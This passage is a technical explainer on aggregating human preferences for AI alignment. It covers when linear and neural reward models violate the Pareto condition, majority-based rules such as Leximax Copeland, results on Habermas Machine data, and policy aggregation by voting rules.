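With unrestricted rewards, the developer could raise c′ above c without changing the rewards of the other answers. A linear reward can rank c′ above c only if θ₂ is more than twice θ₁. But b's lead over c would then be more than three times a's lead over b, although the voters split two to one on both pairs. Correcting this one comparison would therefore worsen the fit on many others. It would also reduce the loss very little, because c and c′ are so similar that any reasonable weights give them almost the same reward. Their comparison has a loss of 0.71 in the best fit, and a tie would lower it only to 0.69.

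The fitted reward is also a weighted sum of the voters' own rewards, but one of the weights is negative. If the larger group's reward has weights (1, 3) and the smaller group's has weights (−1, 0), the fitted reward is about 0.03 times the larger group's reward minus 0.39 times the smaller group's. For a given level of the larger group's reward, an answer therefore scores lower the more the smaller group likes it. A sum with positive weights on both groups, as in the stronger version of Harsanyi's theorem, could not reverse a unanimous preference.

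Ranking two nearly identical answers wrongly can matter because developers apply the same weights to new answers, which may be much further apart. An answer at (−1, 0.5) differs from c in the same direction as c′, but by ten times as much. Both groups would clearly prefer it to c, but its fitted reward is −0.38.

Later training can also magnify a small error. As described earlier, training a language model on a reward r with a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). With β = 1, the error in the table raises the probability of c relative to c′ by about 4%. With β = 0.02, the same error makes that relative probability almost seven times as large.

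*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes the cause as a limited budget for the size of θ. If all voters agreed about everything, the developer could keep making θ larger until every comparison had a loss near zero. Disagreement prevents this, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair produces a high loss on one side's comparisons. With θ limited in size, the fit favours directions in which there are many comparisons or large differences between answers.

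The effect can occur with a single voter if we limit θ directly. Suppose a voter with weights (0.5, 1) compares answers at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and slightly prefers the third to the second. If θ must have length 1, the best-fitting θ is close to (1, 0), which gives the third answer a negative reward and the second a reward of 0.

### Rules based on majorities

In the example, two-thirds of the voters agree on the whole ranking, but the fitted reward gives a different one. Ge and colleagues therefore consider a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. If the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, and some linear reward produces it, the rule should return that ranking. The standard losses fail this condition too.

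Counting only the majority's choice on each pair is a natural fix, but Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only these choices can violate the Pareto condition. A suitable loss on the majority choices does satisfy pairwise majority consistency. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model.

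This failure is surprising because some ordinary voting rules that use only the majority's preference on each pair do respect unanimity, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat in majority contests. But the majority's ranking may be impossible to produce with a linear reward, and the rule then has to reverse the majority on some pair. Because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% majority, it may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

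Ge and colleagues repair this with a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which fills the ranking from the top.

1. It lists every pair on which all voters agree. The final ranking must respect all of these.
2. It computes each answer's Copeland score, the number of other answers that it beats by majority.
3. For first place, it takes the answer with the highest score among those that some permitted linear reward could rank first.
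4. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled.

Each check in steps 3 and 4 is a linear program, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of answers. The procedure cannot get stuck, because each voter's ranking is linear and respects every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both conditions. It also ranks an answer first whenever a majority of voters do, and an answer in first place stays there if a voter moves it up.

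However, making a rule respect unanimity can sacrifice separability, the property that if two groups of voters would each get the same ranking separately, they also get it together. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters. When restricted to linear rankings, it is separable but can reverse a unanimous preference. Adding the Pareto condition as a constraint prevents such reversals but destroys separability. Leximax Copeland also lacks separability.

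The new rule also gives minorities little influence. In the example, it returns the larger group's ranking in full, and it would do so even if the voters were split 51% to 49%. Bradley-Terry fitting at least accounts for the size of the majority.

### How often it happens in real data

Leximax Copeland assumes that some linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, which may not hold for real people. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order. If everyone likes the middle answer best, no linear reward agrees with them, and the rule cannot even choose an answer to rank first.

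*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) avoids the assumption by adding an adjustment ε_c to the reward of each answer c, which becomes θ · x_c + ε_c. A linear program finds the smallest total adjustment for which the rewards respect all unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that the method keeps after breaking any cycles. With the adjustments, the program always has a solution.

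But the adjustments exist only for answers in the data, so a developer has only θ to use on new answers. A second program therefore also penalises the amount by which θ alone falls short on each pair. This allows larger adjustments in order to get a better θ.

They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written. Each trial used 500 elections, with 768 features for each of the 2,000 statements. The table shows the percentage of preferences that θ alone reverses.

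| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| First program | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Second program | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

Bradley-Terry reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, and the second program about one in 230. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs, roughly 750 per trial, were unanimous. Violations are uncommon in these data but not negligible. The two differ more on majority preferences, of which Bradley-Terry reversed more than a fifth.

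The programs have an advantage in this test because they directly target the preferences used to score them, which are also the ones used for fitting. The results do not show that their θ would do better on new statements. With 768 features, a linear reward can usually rank the four statements in one election in any order. Conflicts arise because the same θ must be used for all 500 elections, and a method that fits those elections more closely may also fit more of the noise.

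Agreement among five people is also weak evidence that a whole population agrees. If 80% of a population prefers one statement, five random members will all prefer it about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Reversing a preference that all five share may be a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily override a consensus in the population. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they defend studying it because every usual voting rule respects unanimity, and a method that ignores it fails to meet that standard.

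### Neural reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters most when the voters are principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, written principles guide comparisons such as which answer is more helpful or less harmful. There may be only a few principles, so they often agree. If the reward model violates the condition, an answer that is less helpful and more harmful than another can still get the higher reward, even though it is dominated in the sense used earlier for agents.

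Their simplest example has four answers scored on helpfulness (x) and harmlessness (y), with twice as many votes for helpfulness. One answer is at (0, 0), and a second is very slightly better on both scores. The other two, at about (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75), are more helpful but more harmful. The best Bradley-Terry rewards for these two are about 0.52 and 0.88 above the first answer's, and the formula −x − y gives the same gaps. The fitted reward is therefore close to −x − y, so any new answer that is both more helpful and more harmless than another gets a lower reward.

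A more flexible model would avoid this failure, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that others remain. They construct a failure for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d using d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The extra answers prevent the polynomial from correcting its ranking of the pair on which everyone agrees. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture, but do not prove, that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the design behind current language models.

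These theorems show that greater flexibility does not guarantee unanimity, but they do not establish how often neural reward models violate it. The failures depend on answers placed to exploit a particular class of models. In practice, developers often train the features along with the final weights, and a large network may be flexible enough to give most answers in its training data nearly any reward. It would then behave much like the Borda count on those answers and respect unanimity, but it might not on new answers, which reward models are built to score. The violation rates from the Habermas Machine data are for linear rewards on fixed features, so they are not estimates for neural models either.

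Another possible remedy is to change the data. A linear voter compares two answers by the difference between their features, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the differences in the data cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on answers outside the data. The result also requires that at least two voters differ and that the loss meet mild conditions. With such data, turning θ towards a voter's weights always lowers that voter's loss. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, a small turn could bring it closer to every voter's weights at once, so it could not be the best fit.

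Rescaling each difference easily makes the lengths equal. Equal lengths are necessary in general, because Bradley-Terry can fail when lengths vary, even if the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is much harder with hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take. They suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collecting more such comparisons.

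Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with these ideal data, but they doubt it is desirable. With two groups of voters, it requires the reward to switch completely from the second group's weights to the first's as the first group grows from 49% to 51% of voters. A compromise between the two sets of weights may be better.

### Voting on policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply voting rules to policies instead of using a shared reward model. They assume that each person has a known reward function in the same environment and prefers policies with higher expected reward. Adding up the reward functions would again make the result depend on the arbitrary scale of each person's rewards.

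Voting rules avoid this problem because they use only each person's ranking. There are infinitely many policies once an agent can randomise, so Alamdari and colleagues describe each one by how often it takes each action in each state. These descriptions form a convex set, and a policy's rank for a person is the share of the set's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total share across people. Another rule, max-quantile fairness, makes the lowest share as high as possible. There is always a policy that gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%.

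Many of Alamdari and colleagues' rules amount to setting a minimum expected reward for each person, which usually leaves many policies to choose from. They rescale each person's expected rewards to run from 0 to 1 and pick the remaining policy with the highest total. This last step guarantees that the chosen policy is Pareto optimal in expected rewards, in the strict sense, among all policies including randomised ones. Any policy that dominated it would also meet every minimum and would have a higher total.

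They claim a weaker guarantee for every policy in the "proportional veto core", which lets any x% of the people veto x% of the policies, up to a small tolerance ε. The guarantee is that no other policy can improve on such a policy by ε for everyone. But the tolerance in the veto rule is a share of the policies, not an amount of reward, and the two can be very different. Suppose one person chooses among eleven actions, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. A policy that takes the rewarded action 30% of the time is better than about 97% of all policies, so it is in the core when ε = 0.1. Yet always taking that action would add 0.7 to the expected reward, so the final step is essential.

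For a single question with a fixed list of possible answers, Pareto optimality of the policy is a stronger guarantee than the Pareto condition on reward models. A Pareto-optimal policy never gives an answer when everyone prefers another one on the list, because moving the probability to the preferred answer would be a Pareto improvement. A language model trained with the usual penalty for departing from its starting model can still sometimes give the worse answer, even if the reward model ranks the two correctly.

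The method needs much more information, however, because it requires each person's exact reward function and a finite list of states and actions. Even with this information, some of the rules are hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that monitors five warehouses and can visit one at a time. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse. The table gives the Gini index of inequality and the geometric mean of the five rescaled rewards.

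| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest minimum reward, then next lowest, and so on | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The first two rules do badly because they use the original rewards, and some people's rewards are on much larger scales than others'. Both rules also pick Pareto-optimal policies, but the policy with the highest total almost ignores one of the five people.
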